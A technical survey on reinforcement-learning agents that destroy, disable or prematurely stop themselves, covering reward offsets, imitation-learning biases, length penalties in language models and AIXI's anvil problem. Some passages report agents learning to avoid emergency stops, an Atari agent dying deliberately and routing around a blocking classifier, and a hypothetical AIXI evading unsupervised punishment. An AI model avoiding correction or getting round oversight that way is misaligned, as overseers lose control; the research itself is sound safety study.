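# Agents that end their own ability to act: self-termination and keeping options open

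## What it means for an agent to end its own ability to act

An autonomous agent is a system that picks its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a warehouse robot, a game-playing program or a language model that runs commands on a computer. Some of these actions can leave it unable to act afterwards, or able to do far less. A robot can drive off a cliff, and a program can delete the files it runs from. Self-termination is the extreme case, in which an agent's own action stops it from taking any more, whether by design, by choice or by accident. In milder cases, the agent keeps running but can reach fewer outcomes. This subject only partly overlaps with that of people switching an agent off, because here the agent's own action causes the loss of ability.

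Most of the exact results come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent uses rewards to learn which actions to take. Decision theory adds an account of the value of keeping a choice open.

### Agent, environment and value

Reinforcement learning models an agent's activity as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment returns a new observation and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing the next action from what it has observed. The value of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted less. This sum is R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …, where R1 is the next reward, R2 is the one after it, and so on, and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. An agent with γ = 0 counts only the next reward, while one with γ close to 1 also gives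 substantial weight to rewards many steps away.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, including a robot's motors, limbs and sensors. Little remains inside the agent except the policy. A fall that smashes the robot is therefore an event in the environment, and nothing in the agent-environment loop identifies it as the end of the agent that caused it.

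The chapter also describes a robot that collects empty cans. It can search, wait or recharge, and it loses 3 points if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A variant of this example illustrates self-termination by putting the robot on a raised platform and replacing the rescue with a ledge. Working once earns a reward of 1 and drains the battery, recharging earns 0 and refills it, and stepping off the ledge earns 0 and wrecks the robot, after which every reward is 0. With γ = 0.9, a fully charged robot that alternates between working and recharging collects 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, worth 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. When its battery is low, going to the charger is worth about 4.74 and stepping off the ledge is worth 0. If γ is 0, the robot with a low battery has no reason to choose the charger over the ledge, because both earn 0 at the next step and they differ only in the rewards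 that come later.

### Finishing, ending, and losing the use of one's actions

Suppose the robot's job is to move twenty crates. If it moves the twentieth and stops, it has finished a task and could start another tomorrow. If it goes over the ledge and breaks, it has self-terminated. If it instead lands on its back in a pit with its battery and computer intact, the program still sends commands to the wheels, but none of them affects the crates. This is incapacitation, in which the agent still runs but its actions no longer affect some range of outcomes. If the robot stays on the platform and nudges one crate over the edge, it has lost an option but continues with the other nineteen.

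Standard software does not distinguish between the first two of these outcomes. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes a widely used programming interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, in which a single "termination" signal covers success, failure and any other state that ends an episode (one run of a task). A learning algorithm then sets the value of everything after that signal to zero. Sutton and Barto's chapter uses the same convention. All episodes end in one terminal state, and only the rewards collected along the way distinguish success from failure.

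The interface has a second signal, truncation, for a run that stops only because it reaches its time limit. After a truncation, the algorithm estimates the reward the agent would have gone on to earn. Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race of a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line counts as termination, an agent loses nothing by driving so fast that it would crash just beyond the line, whereas truncation gives it a reason to stay on the road.

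Whether an agent is incapacitated or has only lost an option depends on which outcomes one counts. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on inferring rewards from demonstrations, describes a robot that has to push an object across a table and accidentally pushes it off. The robot's arm still works, but no action can now achieve the goal, so the robot is incapacitated for that task. A robot with other tasks would have lost only one of its options. Environments typically don't label or penalize such states, so the agent gets no signal that anything has gone wrong.

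### Traps, irreversible actions and ergodic environments

An absorbing state is one that the agent cannot leave, whatever it does, and researchers usually model death as one. A trap is a state or region from which the agent can never regain the value it could have had. A wrecked robot is in both. A finished episode is mathematically an absorbing state, but it isn't a trap because there was nothing more to earn. A robot stuck in a pit is in a trap but not an absorbing state if it can still roll from one side to the other.

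An action is irreversible if nothing the agent can do later will undo its effect. Many irreversible actions are harmless, and some are the purpose of the agent's work, such as sending a crate away by lorry. Whether an action is irreversible depends on what else the agent can do. A robot that falls into a pit may get out if it can radio for a crane, but not if it has no radio. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lets the agent call for human intervention a limited number of times, and *When to Ask for Help* (2022) gives the agent a reset action, which has a supervisor return it to a starting state.

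An environment is ergodic when the agent can get from every state to every other, so no mistake is permanent. Much of the field works only with ergodic environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) criticise this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* as assuming away the problem of danger. According to *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), current benchmarks also do not treat reversibility as an experimental variable. Its own suite has eight robot-manipulation settings and a parameter from 0 to 1 that controls how severe and widespread the irreversible states are.

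The word "ergodic" also has stricter senses. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives a classical definition that requires each fixed, non-random policy to have a single set of states that the agent keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. Two rooms with an open door between them fail that test, because the policy of always staying put has two such sets, one for each room. Neither room is a trap, though, since the agent can leave through the door. The looser sense is therefore the useful one for asking whether an agent can end its own prospects.

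A delivery robot example shows how a designer can go wrong by looking at average reward per trip when one mistake can end the robot's life. Each delivery earns 100 points, less 1 point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but has a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe one 80. But a robot that always goes direct has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips, and its expected lifetime earnings are about 8,900 points. The safe robot passes that total on its 112th trip.

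An agent can avoid this if its value calculation includes destruction as an absorbing state and it is patient enough. If each trip takes one unit of time and counts for 0.95 as much as the one before, the safe route is worth 1,600 and the direct route about 1,497. At 0.9, the safe route is worth 800 and the direct route about 817, so an impatient agent will keep walking through the crowd until it is destroyed, even if it understands the odds perfectly.

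### How an agent comes to take the step

The robot's step off the ledge can have several explanations, which call for different remedies. The robot may prefer the ledge, meaning that the policy containing the fall has the highest value. This can happen when the designer sets the rewards so that the penalties for continuing outweigh the rewards. The impatient delivery robot is a milder case because it gains nothing from destruction itself, but it prefers a policy that makes its eventual destruction almost certain.

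Or the robot may not foresee its own destruction, because its camera misses the edge or its model of the world doesn't include the possibility of being destroyed. Changing the rewards for falling would not help a robot that cannot predict the fall.

A learning agent may also run the risk in order to find out what the ledge does. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts Atari games, where a losing agent simply goes back to the start, with a robot that drives off a cliff and cannot learn from the mistake. Ordinary algorithms learn about bad states by visiting them. More careful learning does not remove the difficulty by itself. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers a pair of environments that are identical except that two actions have swapped places. If one of those actions leads into a trap, an agent that does not know which environment it is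 in has no way to find out safely, and the paper concludes that it needs prior knowledge or help. Cohen and colleagues prove a harsher result, under an assumption about the true environment: an agent that explores enough to guarantee eventually optimal behaviour in every computable environment will be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. (They use "incapacitated" in their own sense, for an agent that has lost every means of destroying itself, on the ground that an advanced agent unable to do even that has lost a great deal of capacity.)

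Finally, the agent may choose its end as a commitment. Suppose the owners will let the robot onto the platform only if it first sets a timer that will permanently disable its motors at six o'clock. Setting the timer gets the robot a day's work that it would otherwise be refused. It gives up later actions because doing so changes what other people do now. Some designs go further and make shutdown itself the agent's goal.

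### The agent's options and other people's

Optionality is the range of outcomes an agent can still bring about by its later choices. The people it serves have their own options, including correcting the agent, giving it a different job and stopping it. The agent's options and theirs usually grow or shrink together, since people can't use a wrecked robot. But the two can conflict when people have the option to stop the agent.

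In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert watches a robot policy and can press an emergency stop, and the policy then learns from those interventions. The researchers tried treating each stop as a termination, so that no reward could follow it, and they set the extra reward attached to interventions to zero, so that being stopped carried no penalty of its own. The policy still learned to avoid being stopped, because a stop meant losing the reward from the rest of the episode. It also drifted away from its original behaviour, and its success at the task collapsed.

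The policy came to behave in ways that led to fewer stops, though it did not fight over the stop button itself. It protected its own future steps at the expense of what the expert wanted from those steps, so an agent that keeps its own options open does not necessarily do the same for others. The researchers addressed this by counting a stop as a truncation, so that the algorithm still credits the agent with what would have come next.

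### Two formal models of death

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give two definitions of an agent's death in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They mainly study AIXI, an idealised agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, and they warn that real agents may behave differently.

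They use the word "percept" for an observation and reward together. In the first model, death means that no further percept arrives. A policy takes in a history that ends with a percept and gives out an action, so without a new percept there can be no new action, and the loop halts. The probability of death is whatever is missing from the probabilities of the possible percepts:

L = 1 − (the sum, over all percepts e, of the probability of e given the history and the latest action).

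If walking along the ledge gives the robot a 0.7 chance of next observing the platform and a 0.2 chance of observing the yard below, and no other percept is possible, the remaining 0.1 is its chance of death. Mathematicians call a distribution whose probabilities may sum to less than 1 a semimeasure. AIXI needs semimeasures because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output, and no general method can exclude those programs in advance.

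In the second model, the agent dies by entering an absorbing death-state. The probabilities add up to 1 as usual, but once in the death-state, the agent receives the same "death percept" at every later step, whatever it does. That percept includes a reward, whose value the modeller has to choose.

Martin and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises value treats the first model exactly as it treats the second with a death reward of zero, even though the designer never specified that reward. The agent avoids death if its other rewards are above zero and seeks it if they are below. An agent can therefore take account of its own death without explicitly representing it.

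*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a worked example. An agent can choose action 1, which gives a reward of 1 and is safe, or action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. Always choosing action 2 would have a value of 2 if the agent were sure to survive, but the chance of ending reduces this to 2/3, so action 1 is better.

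Wyeth and Hutter also doubt that missing probability should mean death, and know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. A hypothesis may stop making predictions because it has nothing more to predict, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. One cautious way to handle ignorance is to assume the worst continuation that the reward scale allows. If the lowest possible reward is zero, this gives the same values as the death reading. In the example, the lowest possible reward is 1. Filling the gap with 1s instead of 0s raises the value of always choosing action 2, the risky action, from 2/3 to 4/3, which makes it the better choice. The choice of reading can therefore change what the agent does, though Wyeth and Hutter do not claim to have shown that pessimism is the right response to ignorance.

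Cohen and colleagues decline to define destruction. They mention two candidate definitions, that all future rewards are zero and that future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. They also raise a problem for such simple definitions. An agent might arrange for a copy of itself to continue its work on another machine before the original starts receiving only empty observations and zero reward. The death-state model counts the original as dead, but on some theories of personal identity the agent has survived.

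## Rewards that make stopping the best choice

A robot may step off a ledge because its rewards make falling its best option. Most reinforcement learning software assigns zero value to everything after an episode ends, so an agent that maximises value will stop whenever it expects a total reward below zero from continuing. Whether stopping is the best or worst option therefore depends on how the designer scored everything else.

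### The zero that comes with death

Martin and colleagues formalize this argument in their Theorem 5, which states that their two models of death are equivalent. The value of a policy is a sum of rewards, each multiplied by its discount weight and its probability. Replacing the missing probability with a death-state keeps every term of that sum and adds terms for the death percept, each with a reward of zero. Every policy therefore has the same value in both models.

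If an action is certain to kill the agent, every percept has zero probability of following it. Each term in the action's value is multiplied by one of these probabilities, so the value is exactly zero.

Theorems 7 and 8 compare death's value of zero with the value of the agent's other actions. Both assume that the agent knows the true probabilities of its environment, that rewards are bounded, and that the agent always has at least one action whose value is not zero. In Theorem 7, no reward is negative, so that action must be worth more than zero and the agent never chooses certain immediate death. In Theorem 8, every reward is negative, so any action that might let the agent survive is worth less than zero and the agent chooses certain immediate death whenever it is available. The rewards must be strictly negative because an action that earned zero for ever would tie with death.

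The theorems cover only deaths that are certain and immediate. The impatient delivery robot had positive average earnings on every trip and still preferred the route that would eventually destroy it. This doesn't contradict Theorem 7, because a 1% risk per trip is not certain death. An agent that has to learn its chances of survival may also behave differently from one that knows them. Neither theorem applies when some rewards are positive and others negative, as in many practical tasks.

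Adding a constant to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. Martin and colleagues show that it can for their agents, because the reward for death stays at zero while the others change. If the other rewards run from 0 to 1, death is the worst possible outcome, but if the designer subtracts 1 from each of these rewards, death becomes the best. They suggest that a designer might do this deliberately as a safety device. Multiplying every reward by a positive number has no such effect, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

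### Why the length of an episode matters

Adding a constant c to every reward in an episode of T steps raises the episode's value by c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ). If every episode has the same length, all policies gain the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. If episodes can differ in length, a positive constant favours policies that make them longer and a negative constant favours policies that make them shorter. The ranking would also stay the same if the agent kept receiving c forever after the episode ended, since every policy would then gain c/(1 − γ), but standard software gives no reward after the end.

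Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 loses 1 point on each of ten steps and then receives a goal reward R. After discounting, the penalties add up to −(1 − 0.9^10)/(1 − 0.9), or −6.51, and the goal reward is worth 0.9^10 R, or 0.349R. Continuing is therefore worth −6.51 + 0.349R. If the agent can stop at once for zero, it will do so unless R is greater than about 18.7. A goal reward of 15 would be too small to keep the agent going, even though it exceeds the 10 points lost along the way.

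The goal reward R needed to make continuing better than stopping rises faster than the distance to the goal, from about 6.9 at five steps to 72.3 at twenty. Uncertainty about reaching the goal raises it too. If the agent receives the penalty for all ten steps but reaches the goal only half the time, R has to be greater than about 37.4. An agent early in training may succeed much less often, so it can learn to quit a task that would be worth finishing once it had some skill.

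The table below shows the effect of adding a constant when the goal reward is 5. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and stopping at once always earns zero.

| Added to every reward | Value of stopping at once | Value of walking to the goal | Value of wandering for ever | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4.77 | −10 | Stop |
| 1 | 0 | 2.09 | 0 | Walk to the goal |
| 2 | 0 | 8.95 | 10 | Wander |

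Walking to the goal is the best choice only if the constant is between about 0.70 and 1.67. Below that range, the agent has a termination bias, meaning it tends to end the episode early because of how the rewards are set, not because of the task. Above it, the agent has a survival bias and delays finishing to keep collecting rewards.

### Biased rewards in imitation learning

Both biases appeared in adversarial imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a reward that a designer wrote. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which dates from 2016, trains a classifier called a discriminator to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. Its output D is the estimated probability that an action came from the expert. The designer still has to choose a formula that turns D into a reward. Two common choices are −log(1 − D), which is never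 negative, and log D, which is never positive. Both give the agent more reward when D is higher, but they have opposite effects when the agent can influence how long an episode lasts.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the problem with a three-state environment. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent can also go back from state 2 to state 1, and in the example it does so once before finishing. The step back earns about 0 under the positive formula, because the expert never takes it. Each step from state 1 to state 2 earns about 0.30, and the step to the goal earns about 0.48. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route is worth about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, because on the detour the agent collects the 0.30 twice.

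They then tested the positive formula on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns a bonus for each step it survives. They left the discriminator untrained, with an output of 0.5 for everything, so the agent received the same positive reward whatever it did. It still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, and it outperformed an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned from the expert. When the task was to move a simulated robot arm to a block as quickly as possible, the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

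The negative formula has the opposite problem. It penalises every step, so agents end episodes early in environments where the goal is to survive. A related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses log D − log(1 − D), which can be positive or negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that AIRL also has a termination bias at the start of training. The discriminator easily tells an untrained agent's actions from the expert's, so most of the rewards are negative, and agents often learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

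Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020), in *DERAIL*, turned the three-state example into two diagnostic tests. The agent alternates between two states for up to ten steps, and from one of them it can end the episode by moving to a terminal state. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the best policy is to keep going until time runs out. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so the best policy is to end the episode at the first opportunity. An algorithm that is biased towards long or short episodes will do well on one test and badly on the other.

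They trained each imitation algorithm on demonstrations from an optimal expert, using 15 random seeds. Two public implementations of GAIL matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. A third GAIL implementation did the reverse. A researcher who ran only one of the two tests could easily have mistaken an implementation's bias for skill.

An algorithm that learns from comparisons between short clips of behaviour matched the expert on some seeds and did no better than random on others. It compared clips of equal length and ignored that some of them ended the episode. Since every step earned the same reward, the comparisons gave it nothing to learn from, so the agent kept the reward function its network happened to start with.

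### An agent that died to score more points

An agent can also seek death when its rewards are positive, if death isn't final. In the Atari game Road Runner, the player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the Coyote, and loses a life if the Coyote catches it. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes an exploit that researchers had already seen. The agent kills itself at a precise moment on level 1, which makes it repeat part of that level. It earns more there than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. Theorem 7 doesn't rule this out, because the agent keeps collecting rewards after it dies.

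Saunders and colleagues tried to prevent all deaths on level 1. A person watched the agent play for 4.5 hours and blocked fatal moves, and a classifier trained on that person's decisions then took over. With an early version of the classifier, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames they rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent had found another way to die, by moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting for the Coyote. The classifier presumably failed to recognise this position as dangerous because it looked different from other dangerous positions. The researchers corrected errors in the training labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight. Blocking had made the exploit harder to carry out, but the agent could still gain reward from it.

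Instead of blocking the fatal moves, they also tried a penalty for dying that was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so dying was never worthwhile. The agent kept dying anyway, and at random times it got stuck in a policy that killed it quickly. In Pong, where they imposed a similar penalty for entering a forbidden zone, they traced the repeated mistakes to forgetting. The agent had to go back into the zone from time to time to relearn how bad it was. Correct rewards are therefore not enough if the agent forgets what it learned from them.

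### Repairs and where they fail

Kostrikov and colleagues fix the bias in imitation learning by giving the absorbing state its own reward. They add an indicator to each state that shows whether the episode is over, and they extend both the expert's and the agent's episodes with the absorbing state. The discriminator then learns this reward as it does for any other state. If the expert finishes quickly and the agent takes longer, the absorbing state looks like expert behaviour and gets a higher reward. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned its tasks from noisy human demonstrations.

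The weakness is that one finished state represents every kind of ending. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) tested the repair in five small grid worlds, three of which could end in failure as well as success. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent has to open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode. In DistShift, it has to reach a goal without touching lava. The other two worlds, Empty and DoorKey, end only when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

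Jena and colleagues instead propose a "neutral" reward, log D − log(1 − D), which AIRL also uses. The table gives the share of runs in which each method succeeded.

| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Always negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Learned reward for the finished state | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
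| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

On GoToDoor, agents using the learned reward for the finished state did about as well as if they had opened a door at random. A large part of an agent's expected reward can come from being finished, and the agent gets that part whichever door it opens. The comparison is limited because Jena and colleagues tested their own variant of the repair, which learns only from the agent's current behaviour, whereas the original reuses past experience. Each success rate also comes from only 60 runs, so the gap between the neutral and negative rewards on GoToDoor is two or three runs.

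The argument for the neutral reward assumes a perfect discriminator that gives +1 for an expert action and −1 for any other. With an always-positive reward of 1 or 0, an agent earns more by looping just short of the goal than by finishing whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618. With the neutral reward, each pass round the loop includes a penalty, so finishing is better at any discount factor. An agent that ends the episode with a wrong action also gets −1 where the expert would have got +1.

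The objection from Kostrikov and colleagues still stands, because this argument applies only to an agent that already follows the expert until the last step. An agent that cannot yet imitate the expert at all would lose a point on every step, so its best choice is to exit as quickly as possible. The neutral reward works only if the agent starts to resemble the expert before it learns to quit. That happened in these grid worlds, where demonstrations were about ten steps long, but on a harder task the agent may have more time to learn to quit.

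In ordinary reinforcement learning, the simplest repair is an offset, a constant that the designer adds to every reward so that failure is no longer the best choice. The designer has to know whether episodes usually end in success or failure, and choose a constant in the right range. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (Kobayashi, 2023) shows how much the offset can affect performance when agents learn to balance a simulated double pendulum, a task that ends when the pendulum falls. With the original positive rewards and a value of zero after termination, one algorithm averaged a score of 8,662. When Kobayashi subtracted 10 from every reward, which made them all negative, it averaged 35.5.

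Kobayashi notes that, in theory, such an offset should not change the optimal policy. That would be true if every episode had the same length, or if the offset continued after the fall. Neither condition holds in this task. Because the rewards are negative, the best policy is to let the pendulum fall at once, so the algorithm had probably learned the optimal behaviour for the rewards it was given.

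His own fix deliberately underestimates the value of ending the episode. It replaces the zero with the agent's estimate of what the final state would be worth if the episode had continued, then subtracts a correction that is never negative, so ending never looks better than carrying on. The correction depends on the change in estimated value over the last step and on the difference between the value before that step and the value of receiving the last reward forever. At γ = 0.99 and his default setting, it is roughly an eighth of these two gaps combined. It shrinks when the agent settles into a steady state, so it is small for an agent that reaches a goal and stays there. The same algorithm averaged 9,358 on the pendulum with positive rewards and 8,132 with negative ones.

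Kobayashi also tested the method on a real robot, a chain of five actuators that hung from a bar and had to learn to swing in time. The rewards were always negative, and the episode ended in failure if a motor drew more than 1 amp. When he set the value after termination to zero, the robot learned to fail as fast as possible. When he left out special treatment of termination, it kept failing in the same way, because its rewards did not depend on the current. The robot learned to swing properly only with the method that underestimated the value of failure. He ran three trials per method.

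The method doesn't distinguish good endings from bad ones, so it can also push an agent to keep exploring after it has succeeded. Kobayashi suggests that this caused a poor result on a version of the cart-pole balancing task, and he blames too little exploration for a poor result on a finger-spinning task. The size of the correction may therefore need tuning for each task, much as an offset does.

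### Step and length penalties in language models

In classic reinforcement learning, the environment usually decides when an episode ends. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model ends its own response by emitting a special token, so it can stop at any step. Developers also often penalise length, which gives the model a reason to stop sooner. One method in that paper gives no reward to any response longer than a set limit, and lowers the limit during training.

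Rewards for agents can have the same structure. *MAGE* (2026), a method for training language agents to explore, gives +10 for success, −10 for failure and 0 for an episode that ends without a clear result. It also penalizes invalid actions and long responses. Before those penalties, an attempt with probability p of success is worth 20p − 10, so an agent that could leave an episode unresolved would do better to do so whenever its chance of success was below one half. This is an inference from the reward values, and *MAGE* does not report observing it.

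Some results fit the idea that penalties make models give up too soon. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that a uniform penalty on each reasoning step severely reduced a small model's performance on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The researchers think the penalty probably suppressed the depth of reasoning that such problems need. According to a survey, *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the developers of the Light-R1 model limited its reward for short answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong early penalties on tool use may teach an agent to avoid tools.

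However, models can also start doing less without any such penalty. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to use tools on video, average tool use fell from 2.5 to 0 by the seventh training step. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) traces a similar decline to the way training assigns credit. Failed attempts often contain more tool calls, partly because models try again after an error, and longer failures can carry more weight in each update. Training then discourages all tool calls, including those that might have helped an attempt succeed. Shorter runs with fewer tool calls are therefore not enough to show that a length penalty caused an agent to quit.

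Penalties don't always reduce effort, either. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) found that a model's reasoning grew longer during training with a length penalty and stayed about the same length without one. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), agents trained with a penalty repeated fewer observations, and their episodes eventually became shorter because they succeeded more often. That comparison used one run per setting. A direct test of termination bias would give agents an explicit way to quit and vary only the penalty for each step. The evidence so far comes from other comparisons, so it makes early quitting plausible but doesn't show how common it is.

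Developers have started adjusting length penalties in ways that should weaken the incentive to stop early. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) reduces the penalty on correct answers to problems that the model rarely solves, which leaves it more room to reason about them. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) applies its length term only to correct answers, so a quick wrong answer earns no more than a slow one. But it scores a response that exceeds the maximum length as worse than a wrong answer, so a short wrong answer is still the better choice on a problem that the model is unlikely to finish within the limit.

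## Agents that cannot represent or learn about their own end

Rewards can steer an agent away from its own destruction only if the agent predicts that destruction. Its model of the world may leave out the hardware it runs on, so the model cannot represent that hardware being destroyed. Even an agent that can represent its death may be unable to learn how likely death is, because no agent records its own death.

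### How AIXI predicts the future

Most of the theory concerns AIXI, the idealised agent that Martin and colleagues study. Hutter (2012) explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI treats its environment as an unknown computer program that takes in the agent's actions and prints out observations and rewards. AIXI starts with every possible program and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 100-bit program has eight times the weight of a 103-bit one. It discards any program whose output differs from what it receives. To choose an action, AIXI considers every way of acting until the end of a fixed lifetime. For each one, it works out the total reward under every remaining program and averages these totals using the weights. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest average.

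AIXI's hypotheses are all computer programs, and no program can carry out this calculation exactly, so none of them contains AIXI.

### The anvil problem

*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two imaginary agents. Alexei stands outside his world, as AIXI does, and interacts with it only through actions, observations and rewards. Emmy is part of her world, so she has to worry about her own workings as well as external hazards.

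Suppose a robot runs AIXI on a computer in its head and picks up an anvil. AIXI can predict what the robot's camera will show as the anvil falls towards the computer. But its formula assumes that it will keep choosing actions the same way whatever happens to the computer. If AIXI expects to gain anything by dropping the anvil, it may destroy its own hardware. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they should reason, call this the anvil problem.

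*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) sets out the problem in a dialogue that draws on arguments by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. After a life spent in a laboratory, AIXI would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it had noticed grit on the camera lens, it might even expect a clearer view once the lens was removed.

The strongest claim, that AIXI cannot represent death at all, conflicts with the semimeasure model, in which some of AIXI's hypotheses stop producing output. Bensinger considers adding programs that halt, but argues that AIXI would give them too little weight. A program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then halts when the anvil lands needs extra code for the halting rule. If that code takes 20 bits, the program gets about a millionth of the weight of an otherwise identical program without it.

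However, AIXI may not need a halting program, because a program in which the smashed robot sends blank observations and zero rewards forever would deter it equally well. A value-maximising agent treats the two cases alike. AIXI could arrive at such a program by learning that broken cameras go dark and broken reward sensors read zero. Bensinger replies that in AIXI's past, runs of zeros have always ended and punishments have always stopped, so the simplest program is unlikely to predict permanent zeros. Both arguments rest on informal, unproven claims about which programs are shortest.

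### Near misses and teachers

AIXI might learn from damage that doesn't destroy it. In Bensinger's dialogue, AIXI's defender suggests holding a magnet to one of its fuses so that it can see its right arm slow down. After many such experiments, AIXI would know which changes to its hardware affect what it can do.

A commenter on the dialogue proposes a better test, in which AIXI runs on several machines in different places that share their data, and loses its sensors and motors in one place each time an accident destroys the machine there. Another commenter objects that a blank feed from one city gives AIXI no reason to care, but that is true only if the lost machine was not helping AIXI earn reward. If five machines earn five points an hour, four earn four and three earn three, AIXI has good evidence that having none would earn nothing. Bensinger doubts that an agent's ordinary experience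 would form such a regular pattern, but engineers could arrange one.

Near misses are less useful for learning about dangers that come without warning, such as a cliff edge. They can also fail when the damage affects memory. If tampering makes AIXI forget that it happened, AIXI can't learn from it.

Hutter proposes using a teacher to guide the agent. He imagines a humanoid robot with AIXI as its brain, whose reward combines its battery level, the condition of its body and signals from people who supervise it. The robot would know almost nothing about the world at first, and without guidance it would run out of battery. A teacher could lower the reward as the robot lifts the anvil and raise it again when the robot puts the anvil down.

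Bensinger gives three objections:

- The teacher can punish only the dangers that the teacher recognises, and AIXI may learn to predict the punishments instead of the dangers.
- AIXI may notice that punishments stop when nobody is near the button, and go to the cliff edge unsupervised.
- A small punishment may not outweigh a large reward that AIXI thinks might lie at the bottom.

For example, if AIXI assigns a 1% chance to a reward of 1,000 points at the bottom of the cliff, the jump has an expected gain of 10 points, so a 5-point punishment won't prevent it. The punishment has to be about as large as all the reward AIXI could otherwise earn.

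Hutter's sensors partly answer the second objection, because a damage sensor keeps working when the teacher leaves. Bensinger also overstates his claim that a good Bayesian (an agent that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) would test whether the punishments have stopped. AIXI would test this only if the expected benefit exceeded the expected loss, and a teacher can influence both. The first objection is harder to answer, because neither a teacher nor a sensor covers a danger that nobody foresaw.

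Bensinger cites the fact that people don't drop anvils on their own heads as evidence that a better design is possible. A commenter replies that his children would have been maimed or killed by now without their parents' precautions. A young agent may therefore need supervision even if it has the right kind of self-model.

### Putting the agent inside its world

Bensinger wants to replace AIXI with an agent that looks for the simplest world in which something like itself would exist. The agent would have revisable "bridge hypotheses" about which physical processes produce its experiences. It could find evidence that a particular computer does its thinking, and it could treat the destruction of that computer as an event like any other. Bensinger admits that he offers no algorithm and that a formal version might have worse flaws than AIXI.

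In the 2022 AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy discusses a formal theory she developed with Alex Appel for agents that treat themselves as part of the world they predict. The theory builds on her earlier work on how an agent can learn when the true environment may not be among its hypotheses. A physical AIXI would be in that position, because none of the programs it uses as hypotheses describes a world that contains it.

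In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes a related change to what the agent values. The agent should judge how well things are going from its learned model of the world, not directly from its observations. He gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him even when he can't see them. Such an agent could care about what happens after its own observations stop, and might protect itself to keep feeding the dogs. But Hibbard's aim was to stop agents from manipulating their own sensor readings, and his method does not supply the missing self-model. The designer also has to describe the dogs well enough for the agent to find them in whatever model it learns.

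Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, partly embed the agent in its world by placing its program in the environment, which can read and rewrite the program at every step. The agent is mortal because a rewrite may leave it unable to pursue its goal. However, an infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs the program, so the model cannot represent damage to the agent's hardware, such as an anvil crushing its processor.

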